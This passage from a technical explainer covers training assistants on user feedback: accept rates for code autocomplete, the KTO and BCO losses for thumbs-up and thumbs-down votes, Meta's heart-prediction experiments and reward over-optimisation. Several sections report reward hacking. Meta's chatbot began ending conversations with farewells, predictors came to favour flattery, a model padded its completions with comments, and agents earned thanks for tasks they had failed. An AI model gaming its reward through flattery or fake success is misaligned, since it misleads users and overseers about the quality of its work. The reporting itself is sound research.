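Still, the two figures together suggest that Tab did more than learn to show fewer suggestions. If the old model had hidden 21 per cent of its suggestions without losing any accepts, its accept rate would have risen by a factor of 1 / 0.79, or about 27 per cent. Cursor reports a slightly larger rise, even though real filters lose some accepts. In a test on past Copilot data, a filter by Mozannar and colleagues would have hidden 25.3 per cent of suggestions. Programmers had rejected 94.7 per cent of those, but at the acceptance rate in that data, the filter would still have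 lost about 6 per cent of the accepts. So Tab probably also changed the suggestions it still showed, making them either better or merely easier to accept.

It's less clear that live clicks were necessary. In 2025 GitHub released three updates to the Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit. GitHub describes using reinforcement learning with a large reasoning model as the grader, and adding training examples in which the right choice was to make no edit. It doesn't mention training on live accepts. The last column below is the product of the two reported changes, with both treated as relative.

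| Model | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Implied number of accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Each row compares a new model with the one it replaced, so the table can't show which product is better. But GitHub's May update achieved almost the same trade-off as Cursor's. A developer can apparently get this kind of result without training on users' clicks, so it is unclear how much the clicks contributed to Cursor's result.

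### Easy accepts

Giving every accept the same reward favours suggestions that programmers rarely reject. If the expected reward is the acceptance rate minus 0.25, a closing bracket that programmers accept 90 per cent of the time has an expected reward of 0.65. A ten-line function that they accept half the time has an expected reward of only 0.25, although it would save far more typing.

Splitting a suggestion into pieces can also increase the total reward. Suppose each line of a five-line suggestion has a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, and the programmer accepts only if every line is right. The chance of acceptance is then 59 per cent and the expected reward is 0.34. Five separate one-line suggestions would have an expected reward of 0.65 each, or 3.25 in total, but would interrupt the programmer five times.

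Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias with a model they had trained on Copilot's logs to predict acceptance. They took correct solutions to 164 short Python problems, cut each off at every possible length, and had the model pick the version that programmers were most likely to accept. When at least the first line of the solution was already in place, the model's pick was within the first fifth of the full solution for over 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was a single token. The experiment may overstate the bias, because the model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had shown, which may have been short.

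GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began to optimise for other measures too, including the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then produced longer completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

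Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion, but Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula. The autocomplete study by Chitnis and colleagues offers a comparison, because its reward for typing speed includes length explicitly. Setting the expected value of that reward to zero gives the acceptance chance at which a suggestion of L characters breaks even:

p = α + β / L

With the study's default reading penalties, the threshold is about 19 per cent for one character and 9 per cent for ten. The reward also grows with the number of characters saved, so accepting a long suggestion earns more than accepting a short one.

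Reinforcement learning brought little benefit in that study. In simulations, the best trained policy scored 9.37, against 9.27 for a simple rule that showed any word with a probability above 30 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Another policy, trained with PPO, saved the most characters but scored lower because it made too many wrong suggestions. When Chitnis and colleagues replaced the default costs with those they had measured in nine real users, the best threshold fell to zero, which means always showing the top guess, however unlikely. Yet as they note, people dislike constant suggestions, so users must care about something besides speed. Cursor's reward lets its developers set t high enough to reflect this dislike, but they can't tell from the accepts and rejects how high that should be.

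(The comparison with Tab is loose. Their policies chose whether to show words from a separate, fixed language model, and they trained on simulated users who never made a typo. Cursor trained the model that writes the code, on real programmers.)

The accept rate is also a poor measure of success for a model that can choose not to make a suggestion. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, about the autocomplete model in the Windsurf editor, points out that a developer could raise the rate just by requiring more confidence, until the model made only obvious suggestions, perhaps once an hour. When JetBrains added a filter, the accept rate rose by 33 to 48 per cent across three programming languages, but the share of code that came from completions fell by 10 to 14 per cent. The groups were small, and none of the falls was statistically significant, but de Moor and colleagues had seen the same pattern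 in their tests on past data. Cognition instead held the frequency of suggestions constant and tried to increase the amount of code in each. It reports an average of 54 per cent more characters per prediction at an unchanged accept rate.

### Silence leaves no evidence

When Tab shows nothing, the reward is 0 whether or not the programmer would have accepted the suggestion. Suppose an unlucky run of early rejections has taught the model to show suggestions in a certain kind of file only once in 1,000 opportunities, although programmers would accept 40 per cent of them. In the simplified case above, the gradient is then 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.15, or about 0.00015. If the model showed these suggestions half the time, the gradient would be 0.0375, or 250 times larger. At the lower rate, the model would still improve on average, but very slowly and from little feedback. If the probability of showing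 them reached zero, the model would stop learning about them.

The formula is symmetrical, so a model that almost always shows a bad suggestion is also slow to change. But developers can find that mistake because it fills the logs with rejections. When the model wrongly stays silent, users have nothing to accept or reject, so the logs don't reveal the mistake. Feedback from similar files may correct this second mistake, since all situations share the same weights, but developers can't count on it.

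Developers can find out whether users would have accepted the suggestions a model withholds by showing a small random share of them. This interrupts people with suggestions that are mostly bad. JetBrains has to switch off its existing filters to collect unbiased data for new ones, which De Moor and colleagues say seriously harms the user experience. They suspect that the resulting shortage of data is why the filter, which sees the finished suggestion, sometimes did worse than the model that decides beforehand whether to request one.

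Requests from users are a gentler source of evidence. In the 2024 study that lists Copilot's weights, de Moor and colleagues used a plugin that let programmers request a completion with a key press. They counted every request as a moment when the tool should have offered a suggestion, even if the programmer then rejected the result. They reasoned that a request shows that the programmer wanted help, while a rejection may only mean that the model wasn't good enough to provide it. This method catches wrongly withheld suggestions only when the programmer thought to ask for one.

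### Live training in other coding tools

The closest commercial parallel is Qoder NEXT, an edit-prediction model from Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's *The Next Evolution Toward Intelligent Editing* describes a 24-hour cycle of collecting accepted, partly edited and rejected suggestions from production logs, training the model on them and releasing it again. Unlike Tab, Qoder NEXT learns by comparing accepted sequences of edits with rejected ones. At first, training penalised every step of a rejected sequence, including correct ones, and the model became too cautious and made fewer predictions. Alibaba Cloud reports a 65 per cent higher acceptance rate after it confined the penalty to the first step where the sequences differ. It gives no starting rate or number of users, so the figure is hard to compare with Cursor's.

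RLinf reproduced Cursor's method on its general reinforcement-learning framework, using PPO to limit the size of each update. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 and overtook a model from the same family about twenty times larger. An AI judge gave the scores, so the result shows that the training machinery works but provides little evidence about learning from real programmers.

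Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* describes a slower approach. Zed, another code editor, trained its model on nearly 100,000 examples from users who had agreed to share data from open-source projects. It reports a 30 per cent better acceptance rate than the previous version. Zed was also testing a method that learns from users' preferences, but it doesn't describe continuous updates from live clicks. Cursor considered its own method highly effective for Tab and later used a similar one for its coding agent, Composer.

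Cognition found in interviews that some Windsurf users considered a model too aggressive, while others considered the same model not bold enough. More data wouldn't remove this disagreement, and Cognition responded by letting users choose how aggressive the suggestions should be. This is roughly like letting each programmer set their own t in Cursor's reward.

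## Learning from stored thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

Few developers release a new model every two hours, as Cursor does, but many more have a log of old conversations in which users gave some answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Most methods for training on stored preferences can't use such a log, because they need two answers to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better, and the log has only one answer to each prompt.

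The usual point of comparison is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a prompt x, DPO scores an answer y by its log-ratio, the same quantity that KL divergence averages:

r = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

Training then tries to reduce a single number, the loss:

DPO loss = −log σ(β · (r_better − r_worse))

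Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, often 0.1, that controls how far the policy moves from the reference. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens, so it can't be computed from only one answer.

### A reference point instead of a second answer

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, compare each answer with a reference point instead. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and usually feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The loss for a single vote is

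thumbs-up: λ_D · (1 − σ(β · (r − z₀)))

thumbs-down: λ_U · (1 − σ(β · (z₀ − r)))

The weights λ_D and λ_U control how much desirable and undesirable examples count. The reference point z₀ is in principle the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. To reduce the loss, training has to raise the rewards of liked answers above z₀ and push those of disliked answers below it. If training makes everything more likely, z₀ also rises and the loss does not fall.

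Measuring the KL divergence properly would require many fresh answers from the policy, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it from a small batch of the log. They match each prompt with the answer to the next prompt and average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, they use zero. They avoid the correctly matched pairs because those answers are often unusually good or bad, which would distort the average. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but it takes little compute.

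The psychology may not contribute much. Both weights are 1 by default, so the standard version has no loss aversion, and Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge gambles. The shape of the formula does matter. Removing z₀ lowered one trained model's score on a set of maths problems from 53.5 to 49.5, and replacing the S-curve with a straight line lowered its score on a reasoning test from 52.6 to 6.1.

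### What the flattening does

The S-curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so a vote has less effect when the answer's log-ratio is far from the reference point. For a thumbs-up, training moves the weights in the direction

λ_D · β · s(1 − s) · ∇ log π(y | x), where s = σ(β · (r − z₀))

For a thumbs-down, the gradient term uses λ_U instead of λ_D and has a minus sign. The expression has the same form as the policy gradient, with a different multiplier in place of the advantage.

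For a thumbs-up with β = 0.1, if the log-ratio is 1 above the reference point, s is about 0.525 and s(1 − s) is about 0.249, almost the maximum of 0.25. If the log-ratio is 30 above, s is about 0.953 and s(1 − s) drops to about 0.045. The vote then has less than a fifth of the effect, because the policy has already learned to favour that answer. A log-ratio of 30 is less extreme than it sounds, since in a 100-token answer it means that the policy makes each token about 35 per cent more likely than the reference did.

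The factor is also 0.045 when the log-ratio is 30 *below* the reference point. In that case, training has made the answer much less likely, but a user has voted for it. If the user pressed the wrong button, it's good that KTO learns little from the vote. But the vote may be right, and KTO then learns little from a hard case that the policy has yet to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data if this happens. With β at 0.01, the factor at 30 below is 0.244, so KTO learns more from hard cases but also more from mistaken votes.

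The protection also takes time to develop. At the start of training the policy and the reference are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and every vote, right or wrong, gets the full factor of 0.25. Flattening discounts wrong votes only after other votes have moved the policy the opposite way, so it helps against scattered mistakes. If most votes on some kind of answer are wrong, because of a timeout or because of who chose to vote, they move the policy their way and flattening discounts the few correct votes.

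### Uneven numbers of votes

Logs rarely contain as many yeses as noes. For n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

λ_D · n_D / (λ_U · n_U) is between 1 and 1.5

With one good example for every ten bad ones, the weight on bad examples (λ_U) would be 1 and the weight on good examples (λ_D) would be between 10 and 15. *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* suggests giving the bad examples more total weight than the good ones where avoiding bad output matters most, as in preventing toxic replies.

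The weights also act as a threshold, much like the t in Cursor's reward. If users would give an answer a thumbs-up with probability p, the average push on that answer is proportional to

p · λ_D − (1 − p) · λ_U

which is positive when p is above λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U). With equal weights, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a fifth of the votes in a log are positive and λ_D is 4, it is 20 per cent, exactly the log's overall approval rate. Balancing the weights thus works as a crude baseline, which compares each answer with the average for the whole log and not with what users expect from that kind of prompt.

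Comparing each vote with the overall approval rate can mislead training when approval depends on the prompt. Suppose a log has 100 votes on writing, 80 of them positive, and 100 on coding, 20 of them positive, so the overall rate is 50 per cent. Training then makes a writing answer with 70 per cent approval more likely, even though it is worse than usual for writing, and a coding answer with 30 per cent approval less likely, even though it is better than usual for coding.

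### Training the policy as a classifier

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from a simpler idea, which is to treat the votes as a sorting task. Their method, BCO, trains the policy so that its own log-ratio tells good answers from bad:

thumbs-up: −log σ(βr − δ)

thumbs-down: −log σ(δ − βr)

These are the standard losses for a yes-or-no classifier, with δ as the dividing line. Jung and colleagues prove that for any pair of answers, the two losses together are always larger than the DPO loss. Write a for βr_better − δ and b for δ − βr_worse. The DPO loss is log(1 + e^−(a+b)), while the classifier losses add up to

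log((1 + e^−a)(1 + e^−b)) = log(1 + e^−(a+b) + e^−a + e^−b)

The extra terms are positive, so the classifier loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, and lowering it limits how large the DPO loss can be. However, the classifier loss may be much larger than the DPO loss. If βr is −3 for the better answer and −5 for the worse, the DPO loss is 0.13. The classifier loss is 3.06 with δ at zero, but only 0.63 with δ at −4, halfway between the two scores. BCO therefore sets δ halfway between the average scores of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples, and updates it during training.

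KTO doesn't let its estimated reference point, z₀, fall below zero. Jung and colleagues consider this a flaw. As a policy moves away from the reference model, its log-ratios on the reference model's own answers become negative on average, so a reference point stuck at zero limits how far the policy moves. In their KTO runs, z₀ fell to zero early on, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model than it did with DPO or BCO.

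The two methods also treat surprising votes very differently. The table gives the factor that multiplies the update for one thumbs-up, with β = 0.1 for both methods.

| Log-ratio relative to the reference point | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|
| 30 below | 0.045 | 0.953 |
| 1 above | 0.249 | 0.475 |
| 30 above | 0.045 | 0.047 |

BCO learns most from votes that contradict the policy, so it keeps the hard cases that KTO drops but lacks KTO's protection against mistaken votes.

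The proof concerns two answers to the same prompt, and a log has no such pairs. If thumbs-up votes come mostly from writing and thumbs-down votes from coding, a classifier can do well by recognising the subject. The first version of BCO, from April 2024, therefore weights the thumbs-down examples so that their mix of prompts matches that of the thumbs-up examples. In the log above, writing makes up 80 per cent of the positive votes and 20 per cent of the negative ones, so a thumbs-down on writing gets a weight of 4 and one on coding a weight of 0.25. At the start of training, the push on the mediocre writing answer is then proportional to 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, and the push on the good coding answer to 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.13. Both now have the right sign, because the weights in effect give each kind of prompt its own baseline. The version Jung and colleagues published in 2025 omits this weighting.

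### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on two families of models from 2023, Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama (7 to 30 billion). They split existing preference pairs, labelling the preferred answer good and the other bad. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with good answers from the dataset. When the models had first learned to imitate good answers, KTO and DPO did about equally well at all sizes. Without that stage, KTO did better on the Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

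Splitting each comparison into two labels gives KTO both answers to the same prompt, which might have helped it. To check, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained another model with only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72 per cent. It won 63 per cent of its comparisons, against 60 per cent for DPO on the full data, a difference within the margin of error. They also discarded 90 per cent of the good examples for Llama-7B, leaving one for every ten bad ones, and raised λ_D to 13.33. The resulting model still beat DPO. However, they discarded the examples at random, which is not how users withhold votes.

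An even simpler experiment in the same paper gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, then trained models on them with a version of PPO adapted to stored data. This method matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B, where it did much worse. The match at Llama-13B is better evidence than the matches on smaller models, because none of the methods improved much on imitation alone at up to 7 billion parameters. The method was also unstable and sensitive to its settings.

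Jung and colleagues got weaker results from KTO on newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On two sets of split comparisons, KTO generally did worse than DPO, while BCO roughly matched it. They also used answers that annotators had scored for helpfulness, counting the top score as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. On this data, BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat it only on the smaller ones. The gains did not appear on every test; on one chat benchmark, a Qwen model scored 31.4 before BCO training and 30.5 after.

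The two papers disagree about the curve. When Ethayarajh and colleagues put a logarithm like BCO's into KTO, scores on two benchmarks fell by 9 and 11 points. Jung and colleagues found that the logarithm with δ at zero did about as well as KTO, and that it did better with δ in the middle. The best curve therefore probably depends on the reference point, and may depend on the data as well. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single loss is best everywhere.

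### Later variants

Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly applied these losses to new settings. Jindal, Sang and colleagues adapted KTO to models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing one token at a time (*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, 2025). They replaced the mismatched pairs with the batch's average log-ratio, which can go below zero. An AI judge preferred the trained model to the original in 65.9 per cent of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3 per cent on another. They also found that good examples helped more than bad ones, which fits the weights that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (2026) extends the approach to image models by using a threshold to turn star ratings into good and bad labels.

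Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, dealt with labels that are only partly negative. To adapt a model to one person, they treated that person's past writing as good examples and other people's as bad. But other people's writing is mostly competent, and a model that learns to avoid it unlearns competence too. They therefore assume that a share α of the other people's data resembles what the user would like, and subtract it:

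corrected loss = (loss on others' texts − α · loss on the user's texts) / (1 − α)

Both losses on the right treat the texts as bad examples. Ma and colleagues report better results than KTO and BCO on five writing tasks. The same subtraction might suit a chatbot with a heart button, where a missing heart often comes from a satisfied user, though the developer would have to estimate how often. Ma and colleagues also report that BCO's dividing line drifts towards whichever label is more common in a batch, and they fix this by keeping a separate running average for each label.

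Other variants label parts of an answer. *Step-KTO* (2025) adds a good-or-bad label for each step of a mathematical argument, and *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (2025) computes a separate log-ratio and reference point for every token. The token-level version raised accuracy from 93.3 to 94.9 per cent for a female voice and from 95.2 to 95.8 per cent for a male one.

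Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, applied the idea to programs. They had a strong model break correct solutions into functions and write tests for each one. The model being trained then wrote its own version of each function, which they tested by inserting it into the correct program. If three functions work and a fourth fails, ordinary KTO makes all four less likely, while the added loss penalises only the fourth. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this improved on ordinary KTO by 11.5 and 7.7 per cent on two hard benchmarks. These gains appear to be relative, and the untrained model solved only about 5 per cent of either benchmark, so the model solved few extra problems. The method also needs a label for each function, which a thumbs-down on a whole program does not provide. When an AI judge supplied the labels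 instead of tests, it reported too many failures and the trained models got worse.

### Cleaner labels than users give

Most of these tests used split comparisons, and the others mainly used annotators' scores or automatic checks. A split comparison provides one good and one bad answer for every prompt, so the two sets can't differ in subject, and every answer has a label from a judge who saw both. A product's log has none of these properties. Splitting also adds errors, because the worse of two good answers becomes a bad example. Jung and colleagues name the lack of benchmarks with real yes-or-no votes as the main limitation of their work.

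*Learning through Discernment* gives some idea of what less accurate labels can do, though its users were simulated and its small models learned by imitating accepted attempts, with some DPO, rather than by KTO. Each night, a model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted that day. Across 97 two-week runs on a shopping task, models tended to end up worse when more of the accepted attempts were failures (a rank correlation of −0.81). In a customer-service task, where customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked, 80 per cent of the attempts accepted because of customers' reactions were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. KTO's flattening would offer little protection there, because the wrong labels outnumber the right ones.

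## Training a second model to predict users' reactions

KTO and BCO learn only from answers that users have already seen. To get feedback on a new answer, a developer has to show it to a user, who may not vote. A reward model trained on past reactions can score any answer without showing it to a user. It can also score several answers to the same prompt, which provides the comparisons that a product's log lacks. But training then optimizes the predicted reaction, so the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

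Meta has described two large projects of this kind. In one, it trained a chatbot directly on predictions of whether users would react with a heart. In the other, it tried similar predictions but decided not to train the chatbot directly on them.

### Predicting hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (RLUF), Meta first chose a signal by comparing how well hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. Users whose first-day feedback had a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts had 8 per cent higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. Meta adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but this is still a correlation. People who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often, in which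 case a model that gets more hearts won't necessarily retain more users.

Users put a heart on only about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages, so a predictor that always predicted no heart would be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. Meta therefore built a training set of a million examples, 10 per cent of which had hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 if the reply had a heart or 0 if it didn't. For the predictor, Meta used the 8-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model. It altered the model to output one score instead of text and trained it as an ordinary yes-or-no classifier.

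On 5,000 later conversations, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen message with a heart above a randomly chosen message without one 85 per cent of the time. The two messages usually come from different conversations, so part of this success may come from recognising friendly chats. Training a policy requires the predictor to tell apart two replies to the same prompt, which is harder.

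Meta tested this separately on a public set of paired replies that annotators had compared. It threw away one reply from each pair at random and labelled each remaining reply 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. This is encouraging, but the 1s and 0s came from the same mix of prompts, as in the tests of KTO and BCO on split comparisons, whereas real hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and emotional conversations.

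The predictor also gave low scores to refusals, even when refusing was right, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped. The predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and Meta considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

### What a score of 0.5 means

Because hearts are far more common in the training set than in real use, the predictor's scores are much too high as probabilities. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, 100,000 hearts correspond to about 100 million messages, of which 99.9 million have no heart. The training set contains only 900,000 messages without hearts, or one in 111. For any given kind of message, the odds of a heart are therefore 111 times higher in the training set than in reality:

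(0.1 / 0.9) / (0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 111

To convert a score s into a real probability p, one divides the odds by 111, which gives

p = s / (s + 111 · (1 − s))

A score of 0.5 means even odds in the training set, so the real odds are 1 to 111 and the real chance is about 0.9 per cent. A score of 0.1 corresponds to 0.1 per cent, the average for all messages, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to 7.5 per cent. The formula assumes that Meta chose examples at random within each group and that the scores are accurate for the training mix.

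The correction never changes which of two replies has the higher score, so it makes no difference when training picks the best of several. It does matter for averages. An average of raw scores counts a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 the same as a rise from 0.5 to 0.9, although the first adds 0.8 percentage points to the real chance of a heart and the second adds 6.6. Each score has to be corrected before averaging, because an average of raw scores can't be converted into a heart rate afterwards.

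Raw averages can still be useful for comparing models. Meta ran ten earlier versions of its chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared their average scores with changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With only ten versions, the plausible range is roughly 0.80 to 0.99, which is strong enough to help decide which versions to release. However, Meta had not trained any of the ten to get hearts, so none had learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes. The correlation doesn't show that the scores remain reliable once training pushes them up.

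### A live test with three weights

Meta then trained a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, a reward model scored them, and training made the chatbot more likely to produce the highest-scoring one. Researchers call this best-of-n selection, here with n = 4. Meta repeated it for about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, with a KL penalty. If each example required four replies, the reward models scored about 5 million replies. If Meta had shown those replies to users instead, it could have expected around 5,000 hearts.

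Predicted hearts were one of three rewards. The other two came from models of helpfulness and safety, which Meta had trained on annotators' comparisons. Each reward had its own set of prompts. Meta trained three versions with different weights on hearts, keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
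|---|---|---|---|
| Average heart score (raw) | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Real hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with the lower weight (about 1 to 19 per cent, allowing for Meta's margin of error) and by 28 per cent with the higher one (19 to 37 per cent). The true margins are probably wider, because Meta treated every prompt as independent although some users send many.

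The helpfulness score fell by 4 and 16 per cent in Meta's figures. These percentages are hard to interpret because a score learned from comparisons has no natural zero. The difference between two scores is easier to interpret. If this score works in the usual way, a gap of 0.25 between the first and last versions means that annotators would prefer the first version's reply about 56 per cent of the time.

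Training on predicted hearts produced more real ones, so the predictor worked in that narrow sense. Other qualities, which hearts don't measure, got worse. Meta doesn't report whether more users came back, although the link between hearts and retention was a main reason for choosing hearts.

### How farewells spread

The version with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye and wished them a fantastic day, and it did the same on the next two turns.

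Meta traced the farewells to the training data. People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. Most of those hearts were probably for the conversation rather than the farewell, but a yes-or-no label doesn't record the reason. The predictor therefore gave farewells high scores, and training on those scores made them more common. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

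Meta saw reward hacking only at the higher weight, but most of the increase in farewells had already happened at the lower weight, where the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.0 per cent. Counting words would therefore have caught the problem earlier than reading samples of conversations did.

Farewells account for little of the gain in hearts. At the higher weight, about 21,000 more replies per million contained "bye". If each was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would add about 21 hearts, compared with a total gain of about 280. More of the gain probably came from a warmer tone. Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Length changed by no more than 2 per cent, so users weren't just responding to longer replies.

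### Using predictions only to choose examples

Meta was more cautious in its other project. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta aimed to increase engagement, measured as breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much their users interacted with them). The main reward came from a model trained on annotators' comparisons. Meta also trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback, and whether the user would write again within ten minutes.

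Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards, for four reasons. Users often don't vote when the model asks a useful question, then vote for the final answer, so the predictor scores long answers higher than questions. Users also tend to vote at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor learns to give high scores to flattery of the kind that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. The ratio of good to bad votes varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can predict votes well by recognising the use without judging the reply. Finally, a user's mood from earlier turns affects the vote on the latest one.

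The uneven ratios could matter even when a model compares replies to the same prompt, where the use is the same, because a reply can change the subject. A policy trained on such scores could learn to steer users towards the kinds of conversation that get the most favourable votes.

Nie and colleagues therefore used the predictions only to help rank candidate training examples, and kept only the predictors for thumbs-up and for continued conversation. Their models wrote several replies to each prompt from real conversations, and the best reply entered the training set if its score was high enough. This resembles RLUF's selection of the best of four replies, except that RLUF repeated the selection as the policy changed, while Nie and colleagues rebuilt their set of examples once per version.

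In a live test, training a model on prompts from the latest version's conversations gave 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth than training the same model on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. A prompt here includes the earlier conversation, so it reflects the behaviour of whichever model took part. Reward models also quickly became less accurate on new data. One trained on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply 72.5 per cent of the time on its latest batch of data, but only 56 to 58 per cent of the time on the next three batches, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

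### Version 12

The project's clearest failure was version 12, from November 2024. Before each release, Nie and colleagues measured how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old one's. For version 12, this win rate reached 70.7 per cent on user prompts, the highest of any version, but breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9 per cent.

The reward model in this failure was the one trained on annotators' comparisons. It scored each reply separately and was the main reward during training. The failure is therefore evidence about learned rewards in general, not about predicted reactions specifically. Nie and colleagues mention it as a reason for not training directly on predicted reactions, but they don't say whether version 12's reward included any.

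| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues responded by recommending that win rates stay below 65 per cent. Their own results only weakly support this limit, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on user prompts and still raised engagement substantially. The gap between the win rate on user prompts and the win rate on prompts from Meta's staff and contractors looks like a better warning. Only version 12 in the table did very well on the first set but lost to its predecessor on the second. One failure is not enough to set a precise limit for either measure.

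Some unwanted habits don't come from the reward model. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from replies before scoring them, so emojis could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute the increase to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

### The rise and fall of true quality

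Version 12 is an example of over-optimisation, which researchers first measured systematically in 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled data for other reward models, which then served as the reward. As optimisation went on, the score from the trained reward model kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

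R = d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. (This β is unrelated to the one in DPO and KTO.) Quality peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α / β. Since d is a square root, the KL divergence at the peak is a quarter of the KL divergence at which the gain disappears.

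Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with newer models and a different kind of reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, rewarding it with scores from a weaker AI judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model on a separate set of questions. The model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 per cent between steps 400 and 600, while the weaker judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72 per cent. If the weaker judge had simply been too generous throughout, its scores would not have risen while the stronger judge's fell.

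On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Randomly leaving out about half the criteria at each step reduced the fall to 16.4 points, presumably because no single trick then earned a reward every time. Retraining the reward model on new feedback also slows the decline, though the benefit shrinks with each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

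*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that, depending on the errors in a reward, true quality may rise and then fall, rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. It gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. The model still ranks answers perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer can't make answers worse on average. Errors do harm when they favour behaviour that training can make more common, as with farewells.

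### What a KL limit controls

If a developer subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward, the best possible policy is

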